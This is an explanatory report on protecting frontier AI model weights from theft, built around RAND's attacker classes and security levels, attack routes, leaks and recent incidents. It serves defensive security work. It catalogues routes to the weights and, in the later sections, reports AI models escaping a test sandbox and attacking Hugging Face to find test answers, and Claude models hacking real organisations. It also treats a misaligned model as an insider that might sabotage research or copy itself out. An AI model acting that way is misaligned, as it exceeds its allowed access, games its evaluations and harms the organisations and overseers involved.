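# Securing the weights of frontier AI models: threat models and the assumption that attackers hold zero-day exploits

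## What model weights are and what their theft would mean

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, predicts the next piece of a text by putting the text through long chains of multiplication and addition, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They encode nearly everything the model can do, and they are stored as one or more files. Anyone who has the files, knows how the model's layers fit together and has enough suitable chips can run the model.

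*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the American research organisation RAND in 2024, is the standard work on protecting those files. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It deals with frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most capable of their time. Developers also have training data and source code to lose, but the weights merit particular attention, partly because they concentrate the value of everything that went into them. They are also easier to guard than a model's architecture, which many engineers need to know and can memorise. Hardly anyone needs to read the weights themselves, and the files are large. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes.

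Training, the process that sets a model's weights, costs far more than inference, which is running the finished model to produce outputs. In RAND's figures, which are now old, training cost a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word, about three-quarters of a word on average). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

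### The path of a request

Suppose a customer sends a question to a commercial model. Serving systems differ in detail, but most have the same four stations.

The question arrives over an encrypted connection at the API gateway, the public entrance to the service. The gateway checks who the customer is, counts the request against a usage limit and may screen the text for forbidden uses. It then passes the text to a scheduler, which, like the gateway, doesn't need the weights. The scheduler finds a running copy of the model with spare capacity and groups the question with others so the chips can process them together.

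The scheduler sends the batch to a host computer, a server with its own processor and operating system and several accelerators attached. Accelerators are chips, usually GPUs, that do the model's arithmetic. The host turns the text into tokens and sends them to the accelerators. The weights are already in the accelerators' memory, often split across the chips. To produce each token of the answer, the chips read through the weights and do the multiplications. The answer, a few kilobytes of text, then returns by the same route as the question, and no weights are sent with it.

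The weights start as encrypted files in storage. When the service starts, the host fetches them over the network, obtains a key, decrypts them and loads them unencrypted into the accelerators' memory. A readable copy then stays there for as long as the service runs, which for a popular model means day and night.

Encryption at rest protects files in storage, and encryption in transit protects data moving between machines. Both are routine. Encryption in use, which would protect data during computation, is much harder because an ordinary accelerator cannot multiply by a number that is still encrypted. RAND's benchmarks have five increasingly strict levels. They call for encrypted storage at the first level and encrypted transport at the second, but for protection in use only at the fourth, and only "when available". The usual technique is the trusted execution environment, a part of a chip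 built to keep code and data secret from the rest of the machine. A readable copy still exists, but in a smaller area. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society what the field most needed, and this kind of protection came fourth in importance.

All of these stations run software, and software has flaws. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the system should prevent. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and a patch is the vendor's repair. Most attacks use vulnerabilities that have a patch the victim has been slow to install. A zero-day is a vulnerability that neither the vendor nor the wider security community knows about, so no patch exists. The name refers to the number of days the vendor has had to fix it. RAND treats finding and using a single zero-day as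 one route to the weights, and having a ready supply of them as another.

The public service is only one of five environments in which, on RAND's list, a developer has to protect weights:

- training, when the numbers are still changing and the system saves copies as it goes
- the research environment, where staff experiment on trained models, for example by fine-tuning them (training them further on a small set of examples)
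- internal deployment, for the developer's own use
- public API deployment, which can also let customers fine-tune a model or see the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens
- on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs a copy independently

A well-guarded gateway does little to protect model weights that a researcher can copy from a shared drive or that are stored in a partner's data centre.

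### Why a stolen copy is different

A developer cannot invalidate model weights after they are stolen. The stolen file works exactly as well as the original, and nothing the developer does to its own copy affects it. Victims of most other data breaches can still act afterwards. For example, a bank can cancel card numbers and a company can reset passwords, which makes the stolen data much less valuable.

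The best evidence on this comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that hosting sites can take such a model down, which deters casual users, but that motivated people can still find copies others have stored or posted elsewhere. A developer can correct a dangerous flaw in a closed model for every user at once, but it cannot push the correction to someone else's machine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the risks of released weights as spreading "internationally and irreversibly".

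Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training and pays only for inference. RAND names two prerequisites for abusing a stolen model, the computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture, and adds that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Computing power is a real constraint on anyone hoping to serve millions of customers, but a much weaker one on a group that wants a few thousand answers.

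The model's safeguards would not survive a theft either. Some are separate from the weights and would stay with the developer, such as filters on questions and answers, account monitoring, and the power to ban a customer. Others are in the weights, because developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a thief could undo that training at little cost. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments that show this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly a hundred examples, and Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals.

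These results are from older models, and developers have since improved their defences. Filtering harmful material out of the training data can withstand hostile fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training, according to Bengio and colleagues, though it may also remove some useful abilities. OpenAI reported that hostile fine-tuning did not bring its open-weight gpt-oss models up to the thresholds it had set for dangerous capability. So a thief cannot always restore what a developer has left out. But filtering helps least with abilities that are both useful and dangerous, such as finding flaws in software, because developers are unlikely to remove a skill that makes the model valuable.

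Stolen weights would have limited commercial value to a thief. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, since it lacks the chips and the economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price. He adds that weights reveal the architecture but few of the research ideas behind it. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so something comparable to a stolen model may be free to download within months. This short lead is a fair reason to discount the commercial loss but a weaker reason to discount the danger, because defenders would be using those months to prepare for what the model can do, while the thief would already have it without safeguards.

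### Distillation, extraction and stolen know-how

News reports use "model theft" for several things, most of which don't involve copying a model's weights. *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, covers the mass querying of Anthropic's Claude through networks of accounts and the accidental release of 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Neither incident involved copying Claude's weights.

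The mass querying is called distillation. A developer sends another company's model a great many questions and trains a rival model on the answers. In September 2026 the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on a large scale since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. Anthropic had earlier said that three of the six used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fox News. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why the practice is hard to detect.

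The distinction between distillation and weight theft matters to a security engineer, though it may seem academic to a company that has lost customers to a distilled rival. Distillation uses ordinary requests to the model and yields an imitation that the imitator must still pay to train. A developer that notices can stop it by closing the accounts. Closing accounts achieves nothing against somebody who has taken the weights, because they have the model itself. The defences hardly overlap either, since encrypting the storage doesn't prevent distillation and limits on queries don't stop an intruder on the host.

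Model extraction lies between the two. The attacker again only sends queries, but chooses them to calculate the model's actual parameters from the replies. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 conference paper cited in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), showed that this can recover the final layer of commercial models. RAND includes both extraction and distillation among its 38 routes of attack because its scope covers mimicking a model as well as copying it. The experts it consulted broadly agreed that nobody knew how feasible such AI-specific attacks were or would become.

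Lastly, a rival may want the methods rather than the model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some would fit into a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Limiting how many terabytes may leave a building therefore does not protect them. The main remedy is compartmentalisation, so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. This kind of theft has already led to a conviction. According to an Axios report reproduced by Currier (2026), a San Francisco jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

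### The record so far

Model weights have leaked before. In March 2023 a user of the message board 4chan posted a file-sharing link to the 7-billion-weight and 65-billion-weight versions of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. Meta had intended LLaMA only for approved researchers, officials and members of civil society, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023). In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that press reports described as close to GPT-4, and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. RAND cites both episodes and counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking irreversibly. Neither leak required a break-in at the developer, because both companies had already given copies to people they trusted.

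Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. That still seems to be true in early December 2026, though several security incidents this year have given developers cause for concern. In April a group of users got into Mythos, an Anthropic model, reportedly by guessing where it was located, but they obtained only the use of the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, 2026). In July OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox through a vulnerability and targeted the model-hosting company Hugging Face in search of the test answers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). In September researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI, working with Claude, reached OpenAI's private code during a security test (International Business Times, *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break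 Into OpenAI*, 2026). In November Fireworks AI, a startup that runs models for other companies, told customers of a security breach, its second in weeks according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

The absence of a confirmed theft is little reassurance. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. RAND's interviewees from national security said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. A criminal would probably try to sell a stolen model or boast about it, so silence is some evidence that no criminal has stolen one, but it is not evidence against theft by an intelligence service, which would do neither.

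## Which attackers a developer should plan for

An intelligence service and a resentful employee might both want a copy of a model's weights, but a developer that can stop one may be unable to stop the other. Security engineers decide whom to prepare for by writing a threat model, which lists the assets they are protecting, who might attack, with what abilities and by which routes, and what the defence has to achieve. The usual goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability. For model weights, this means that no outsider obtains them, nobody secretly alters them, and the developer can use them when it needs to.

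These choices determine which defences are worth buying. RAND's analysis covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, so confidentiality is the only security goal it considers. It excludes attackers who corrupt a model or knock it offline, however much damage they would do.

General guidance has moved towards letting each company write its own threat model. The Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, leaves organisations to define their own requirements. RAND objects that they then reach wildly different ideas of what good security takes. Such differences may be fine when a company risks only its own money, but not when a theft could harm everyone else. Several developers have also promised to match their security to the abilities of their models, often by naming the attackers they will keep out. These promises are hard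 to compare without common names for the attackers.

### Five classes of attack, five levels of protection

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5.

| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security, for several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the organisation | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
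| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with far less skill and money | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; or, for the insider, significant access | SL3: can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
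| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations by these institutions |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, for years | Up to $1 billion | State resources, plus infrastructure and access developed over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations |

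The classes describe operations rather than the organisations that run them. A skilled hacking group that spends months on one bank may be running an OC3 operation, while the same group's untargeted attacks belong in OC2. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The class names are examples, so an operation is classified by its numbers when the name suggests a different class. The numbers are rough, because RAND sees the classes as thresholds along a continuum.

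The claims of protection are weaker at the higher security levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but for an SL5 system one could only plausibly claim that it thwarts most of their operations. A developer that reached SL5 would have a respectable argument, but no guarantee, that its weights were safe from the strongest states.

The scheme does not specify which level a developer needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who apply the same five classes to the protection of research insights, call their framework descriptive, meaning that it sets out what protection a given asset would probably require against a given attacker. They suggest that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its research insights at level 2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

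### How RAND scored the attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six came from national security agencies and six from the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two were specialists in insider threats.

RAND compiled its list of 38 routes to the weights with their help and from the published record. It included a route if a real attack had used it, if several experts vouched for attacks of that kind that never became public, or if most of those who commented thought it likely to emerge. The experts then scored each route from 1 to 5 on how feasible it was for each class of attacker. RAND showed them the provisional scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could argue in person.

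A score of 1 stands for a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so that 5 means more than 80 per cent. These are some of the results:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software the victim has not updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having a ready supply of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
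| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Taking over the site by military force | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

RAND first assigned measures against each route to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on that route. The score for bribery rises from 1 to 4 at OC3, so measures against it start at SL3. Measures against planted employees start at SL4. In the full table, nine routes score 1 for all attackers up to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5, although RAND's own text counts eight. A company whose security staff have only dealt with criminals could easily overlook all of these routes. RAND then adjusted the levels in further rounds of consultation, partly because defences interact and some must back up others.

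The scores are useful for comparing attackers and for finding the point at which a new kind of threat begins to matter, but they do not give the probability that a developer will lose its weights. The experts had to imagine an average technology company with SL1 security, or a company with a particular defence if the attack route consisted of defeating it. They also counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even when other steps remained. So OC5's score of 5 for bribery doesn't mean that a top-priority state operation has an 80 per cent chance of stealing a well-guarded model with a bribe.

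The cut-off also leaves out some risk. A route with a 15 per cent chance of success scores 1 and requires no measure at that level, yet at least one of ten independent attempts with that chance would succeed about 80 per cent of the time. RAND warns that many attempts raise the total risk. The problem is worst for weak attackers because there are so many of them.

A given score may reflect only a few opinions, because most experts commented on a minority of the routes and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought mistaken. RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" rather than an average. It also discarded opinions that documented attacks contradicted. That was sensible, but it mostly pushes scores up, since records of attacks can prove that a route works but not that it doesn't. RAND nevertheless suspects that the scores are too low for states, which develop some techniques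 years or decades before anyone else discovers them. Nobody tested the levels by having real teams attack systems built to each one, so the levels are expert judgement too.

### What an attack costs a state

Security teams often rate a system by how much it would cost to break into. If a working exploit for Google's Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, as in RAND's example, a target worth less than that seems safe from any attacker who would need the exploit.

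RAND argues that this reasoning fails against states, because a state has usually paid for the exploit already. Some vulnerabilities affect a single target, but those in widely used software work against thousands, and large organisations invest heavily in finding them for repeated use. Such an attacker therefore considers the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more operation.

Suppose a state has spent $500,000 on an exploit and used it 20 times. The average cost is $25,000 per operation, but the next operation will cost less than that because the $500,000 is already spent. It takes staff time and risks the victim noticing the exploit, after which the vendor would repair the flaw and the exploit would lose most of its value. If the chance of discovery is 2 per cent and the exploit is still worth $500,000 to the state, the expected loss is at most $10,000. RAND acknowledges this risk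 of exposure. That risk gives a state some reason to save its best tools for important targets, but the weights of a frontier model may well be one.

An OC4 operation in the table has 100 people for a year and up to $10 million, or $100,000 each, which would pay for little beyond their salaries. The budget excludes their tools, listening posts and legal cover because the state already has them. As a rough indication of the scale of this earlier investment, RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and says North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on such work.

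A developer therefore cannot dismiss OC4 by showing that an attack would cost more than the model is worth to a thief. There are few frontier developers, and a leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so no frontier developer can safely assume it is not a target. Deciding whether to plan for OC5 is harder, because even the strongest states run so few such operations.

### The SL5 Task Force's adversary

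The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort to make the highest security level achievable for frontier developers by 2028 or 2029, has chosen to plan for OC5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its participants include decision-makers at AI companies, national security leaders, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft of a standard, takes its description of the adversary almost word for word from RAND. The adversary has about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who work for years with up to $1 billion and with access that a state has developed over decades.

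They differ from RAND in what they want to protect. Their list of assets includes the models a developer has designated as needing SL5, and the research and software that would help a rival build something comparable. It also includes the inputs to AI systems, which an attacker could use to poison a model or give it a hidden backdoor, and the outputs, which an attacker could use to imitate the model. They aim to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality.

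The draft's list is longer because it considers a developer close to automating AI research entirely. Such a company would get more and more of its value from using its models internally, and rival states would have strong reasons to obtain those models or to prevent others from having them. A state that only wants to hold a rival back could corrupt the training data without copying anything, and limits on the data leaving the building would not prevent that. The draft also counts a compromised or misaligned model as an insider, since it might sabotage research or try to copy itself out.

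Planning for a wider threat model costs more, including in the construction of the building. Thiergart and colleagues base their building requirements on ICD 705, the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. How many of those rules apply depends on whether the developer is worried mainly about the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also about sabotage and stolen research methods. A company that starts construction before settling its threat model may have to rebuild.

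### Attackers who fit the scale badly

RAND's label for OC3 could mislead a developer into thinking that SL3 protects against all insiders. The insider in that class has inside access but little skill or money. A developer's employee who works for an intelligence service has the same access and can also draw on the service's skill and money. Because each class by definition includes the abilities of the classes below it, this person belongs in OC4 or OC5.

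Recruiting such an employee is easier than many people assume, according to RAND, because recruiters need not reveal whom they work for. They might approach somebody who thinks AI is advancing too fast and pose as campaigners for a slowdown. An intelligence service can also train agents long before it chooses a target, since many employers look for similar candidates. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that planted employees are hard to detect. Their main defense at level 4 is to divide up research so that no one person can reach all of it, and at level 5 they add government-style clearances. Thiergart and colleagues designed a five-tier private vetting scheme but leave open whether any private company can screen staff well enough against this adversary without government help.

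Criminals who buy exploits pose a different problem, because their tools may be far better than anything they could make themselves. Help Net Security's *Coruna* reports, citing Google's threat researchers, that a kit of 23 iOS exploits called Coruna moved over about a year from a commercial surveillance operation to state-linked spies and then to criminals looking for money. How the kit changed hands is unknown, but The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026) says the findings point to an active market in second-hand zero-day exploits.

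Insiders also sell exploits. Peter Williams, a former executive at the US defence contractor L3Harris, admitted taking at least eight exploits or exploit components from the company's specialist cyber unit. He sold them to a Russian broker for millions of dollars, and in February 2026 a court sentenced him to more than seven years in prison, CyberScoop reported. The broker claims to resell to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government, according to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025).

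OC3 scored 2 for having a ready supply of zero-days, and a gang with a kit like Coruna deserves a higher score. But the gang still lacks a state's legal cover and wiretaps, and it is unlikely to get an agent hired, so moving it up to OC4 would exaggerate the threat. It makes more sense to leave it in OC3 and strengthen the defences against zero-days. Coruna is evidence that criminals can get good tools, but it attacks phones and not the servers that hold weights, so it doesn't show that they can reach the weights.

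The scheme is least helpful against a developer's own government. Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes a foreign one that wants to take the weights in secret. RAND warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect themselves in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using force or hacking at home. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, for example, the military sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country, where they held at gunpoint employees who resisted. Military takeover scores only 2 even for OC5, partly because the consequences for a foreign army would be enormous and would probably include retaliation. A government seizing a building in its own capital has much less reason to worry about such consequences.

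A developer's home government may not need soldiers to take the weights if it can obtain a court order or the cooperation of the company's executives. RAND also expects that SL5, its highest security level, will probably require help from the national security community, and a developer that accepts this help cannot easily treat the same government as an adversary. The developer should say openly in its threat model that the home government is out of scope, and take that into account when choosing which countries to keep weights in.

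### The objection to a single scale

These cases don't fit the scale because it assumes that each class of attacker has all the abilities of the class below. Attackers differ in money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access, and they can be strong in some of these and weak in others. The scale cannot describe someone with a great deal of access and no skill, for example.

RAND admits that the scale is a simplification, but argues that developers and policymakers need some ordering of attackers to demand more security as models become more capable. It advises readers to pick the class that fits best and then adjust for the differences. It grouped insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment. The measures for the two only partly overlap, and SL3 includes both sets.

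That is a good answer for a developer that has reached SL3, but a weaker one for a developer still working toward it. RAND generally recommends completing one level before investing in the next. It also notes that SL2 does not cover insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer that followed the order strictly would therefore not address insiders until SL3. It could address this by adopting the insider measures earlier, which the scheme allows but does not call for.

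### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's experts largely agreed about what attackers in OC1 to OC3 could do, but agreed much less about OC4 and OC5. They also disagreed widely about physical break-ins, supply chains and espionage, but little about ordinary hacking. Unlike most digital routes, a ready supply of zero-days drew many conflicting views.

The experts' views on defences followed the same pattern. They mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. At the highest levels, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access to them was cut to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

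Some of this disagreement may come from what the experts had seen in their careers. At the workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in May 2025 as part of a study with 20 participants, the group again converged on the lower levels. Some people from conventional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical security, such as shielding rooms against leaking signals, was necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered it essential against states. The intelligence veterans have seen operations that never became public, which is a reason to give their view extra weight, but careers spent on such operations may also lead them to overestimate how often they happen. A developer that recruits its security staff only from other technology companies will probably hear only one side of this argument.

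## The routes to the weights in storage and in use

RAND's 38 routes to the weights fall into nine categories. Only five are specific to AI. The others would apply to almost any valuable secret, and attackers have used most of them against real systems. The examples in the table come from RAND's catalogue of past attacks and research.

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Attacking software the victim has not updated; using flaws that are public but not fully patched; finding and exploiting a single zero-day; having a ready supply of zero-days | One of the largest hacks in British history used a flaw that Microsoft took months to patch properly |
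| Misusing credentials | Deceiving staff; guessing or cracking passwords; finding exposed passwords and keys; using limited access to gain more | In 2022 a hacker got into Uber with targeted phishing alone |
| Undermining access control | Breaking the encryption or login scheme; planting backdoors in it; exploiting flaws in its code; obtaining a secret it depends on | The SolarWinds attackers forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud |
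| Bypassing the main defences | Misconfiguration; less secure copies of the data; less secure ways of logging in | In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an over-permissive access token |
| AI-specific routes | Flaws in machine-learning software and hardware; deliberate compromise of their supply chain; prompts that make a model run harmful code; model extraction; distillation | Somebody slipped a malicious package into an early-release build of PyTorch |
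| Unusual access to data or networks | Reaching networks with no outside connection; side channels, such as electrical emissions; eavesdropping and wiretaps | Researchers extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment |
| Physical access | Reaching the machines directly; leaving infected devices for staff to find; reaching staff devices elsewhere; defeating locks and cameras; opening protected hardware; armed break-in; military takeover | Attackers posing as overnight cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank |
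| Supply chain | Compromising services and equipment the developer uses; compromising outside code it builds into its own; compromising vendors that hold its information | Hackers reached the retailer Target's customer data through its heating and air-conditioning contractor |
| Human intelligence | Bribery or persuasion; extortion; getting an agent hired; financial or legal leverage over the company; access that its own leaders approve | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade |

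### Why strength in one category is not enough

RAND concludes that strong security in one category does not protect a developer from attacks in the others, because an attacker can choose among them. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of success in each of the nine categories and that the chances are independent. An attacker who tries all nine then has a 61 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Closing one category completely lowers that chance only to 57 per cent, while halving the chance of success in all nine lowers it to 37 per cent.

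Attackers also combine categories of attack. Stuxnet, the operation against Iran's nuclear programme, used at least four zero-days. According to a Yahoo News report that RAND cites, the attackers also set up front companies and attacked five vendors to get one mechanic with a USB device into the plant at Natanz.

Encryption protects the weights only while the keys and passwords stay secret. Many experts think side channels are too slow to leak terabytes of weights, but they could leak an encryption key, which is typically 32 bytes long. An attacker with the key can read any copy encrypted with it that they obtain. An intruder with physical access who can't read an encrypted disk can attach a device that records the password the next time somebody types it. RAND is particularly concerned about "break glass" accounts, which give a few people access to sensitive material, sometimes including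 every encryption key, for emergencies or legal reasons. Some of the departments that hold these accounts know little about security.

### Flaws in machine-learning software

AI developers write only part of the software that handles their weights. Outside code often makes up most of an organisation's codebase, and each outside package usually depends on further packages. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two frameworks for building and training models, can have such sprawling dependencies that RAND considers them unlikely to be secure. Anyone who corrupts one of these dependencies can get their own code onto every machine that installs the framework.

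In December 2022, an attacker replaced one of PyTorch's dependencies with a malicious package of the same name, which extracted sensitive data from the computers that installed it. Those computers fetched the package as part of a normal installation, so the attacker did not need a flaw in PyTorch's own code.

An inference engine, also called a serving engine, loads a model's weights and runs the model. It must read the weights, so an attacker who can run code inside it can usually read them too. Many companies rely on the same few engines, so a working exploit for one would be useful against many targets. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025), which studied bugs in general and not only security flaws, examined five of the most popular engines, including vLLM, which Hugging Face uses; DeepSpeed, which is part of Microsoft's infrastructure; and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM.

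RAND's examples of flaws in this kind of software date from 2024 or earlier. ShellTorch let attackers run code on TorchServe, a server for PyTorch models, and a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library also allowed remote code execution. Attackers have exploited vulnerabilities in Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies use in production, to compromise models, reach sensitive data and steal computing power for mining cryptocurrency.

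The engine in turn relies on the GPU driver, the software through which the operating system controls the accelerators. Drivers run with high privileges, so a flaw in one can give an attacker control of the whole host. RAND observed in 2024 that people kept reporting serious flaws in GPU drivers, and that no public bug bounty programmes covered them. The hardware can also leak data. In January 2024, researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs through which a malicious program could read what another program had left in memory, possibly including weights. The flaw matters most where customers share machines.

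More recent work examines both the engines and the tools around them. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) uses fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to find ones that make it misbehave. In November 2026 the cybersecurity firm Alt Security said it had found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that lets AI assistants interact with other computer systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the firm bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services and found ways that flaws in AI tools could expose private networks. The reported findings did not include a breach of Anthropic.

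Fixes were available for five flaws that Alt Security had identified publicly, but not yet for many of those it had disclosed privately. A flaw that the vendor knows about is no longer strictly a zero-day, but prompt updating can't protect against it until the vendor releases a fix. These connecting tools don't normally hold weights, but an intruder could gain a foothold through one that staff run inside a developer's network.

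If a model can run code, an attacker may also be able to break in by writing a prompt that makes the model run harmful code. MathGPT, an application that used GPT-3 to turn users' questions into code, exposed its environment variables this way. These settings often include secret keys.

Newer models have broken into systems without an outside attacker. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, running code on 41 production servers and gaining full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed its own tests with the security company Irregular and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had hacked real organisations, Fortune (2026) reported. Specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked threat models for AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness,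 which now looks low given these incidents.

### Copies outside the main store

A developer can encrypt and monitor the official copy of its weights and still have another copy stolen. RAND mentions backups, copies that research teams keep for convenience, and checkpoints (versions saved during training) that nobody remembered to delete. The security team may not know these exist. Uber, for example, kept backups of databases with user data in a less secure environment, and attackers found them.

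Some internal copies are more dangerous than the model the public uses. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on security at frontier developers, lists several kinds:

- "helpful-only" models, which lack built-in safeguards and which staff use for research and safety tests
- "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour
- versions with more skill or fewer restrictions in sensitive fields, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Cyber
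- versions that researchers train further on hazardous material, such as biological data, to find out how dangerous a model could become

A thief who stole a helpful-only model would have no safety training to undo. But a version that only a small research team uses may never go through the evaluations that would trigger stricter security. The essay proposes that developers keep an inventory of all their internal models, screen them automatically, and by default give stronger protection to any that are riskier than their best public model.

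A developer cannot protect copies of the weights it has lost track of, and an inventory of them costs less than most of the measures for stopping a state attacker. Stricter protection will be harder to achieve, because although a model that only answers questions can sit behind a narrow interface, researchers who retrain a model or examine its internal workings often need much fuller access to the weights.

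### Contractors, suppliers and staff

Developers also rely on outside companies that hold their data or control access to it. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through one of Okta's vendors, and so got access to 366 companies. ChaosDB, a set of attacks on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, let outsiders take over customers' accounts remotely, however carefully the customers had configured them.

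In April 2026, members of an online forum used Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation. One member was a contractor working for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group located the model by combining this person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. They then used it regularly, but said they did not use it for cybersecurity purposes.

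Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems. No report mentions a zero-day, and the group doesn't seem to have needed one. The group could use a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, but did not get its weights. This was still a serious failure of access control.

In October, the security startup Cathedral tested Anthropic under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had set up Cathedral a few months earlier. Within 12 hours, its AI agents found ways into Anthropic's business systems through other companies' sales, personnel and IT software (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents reached pay details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

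Anthropic says they did not reach customer conversations, source code or weights. It also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral has exaggerated the findings.

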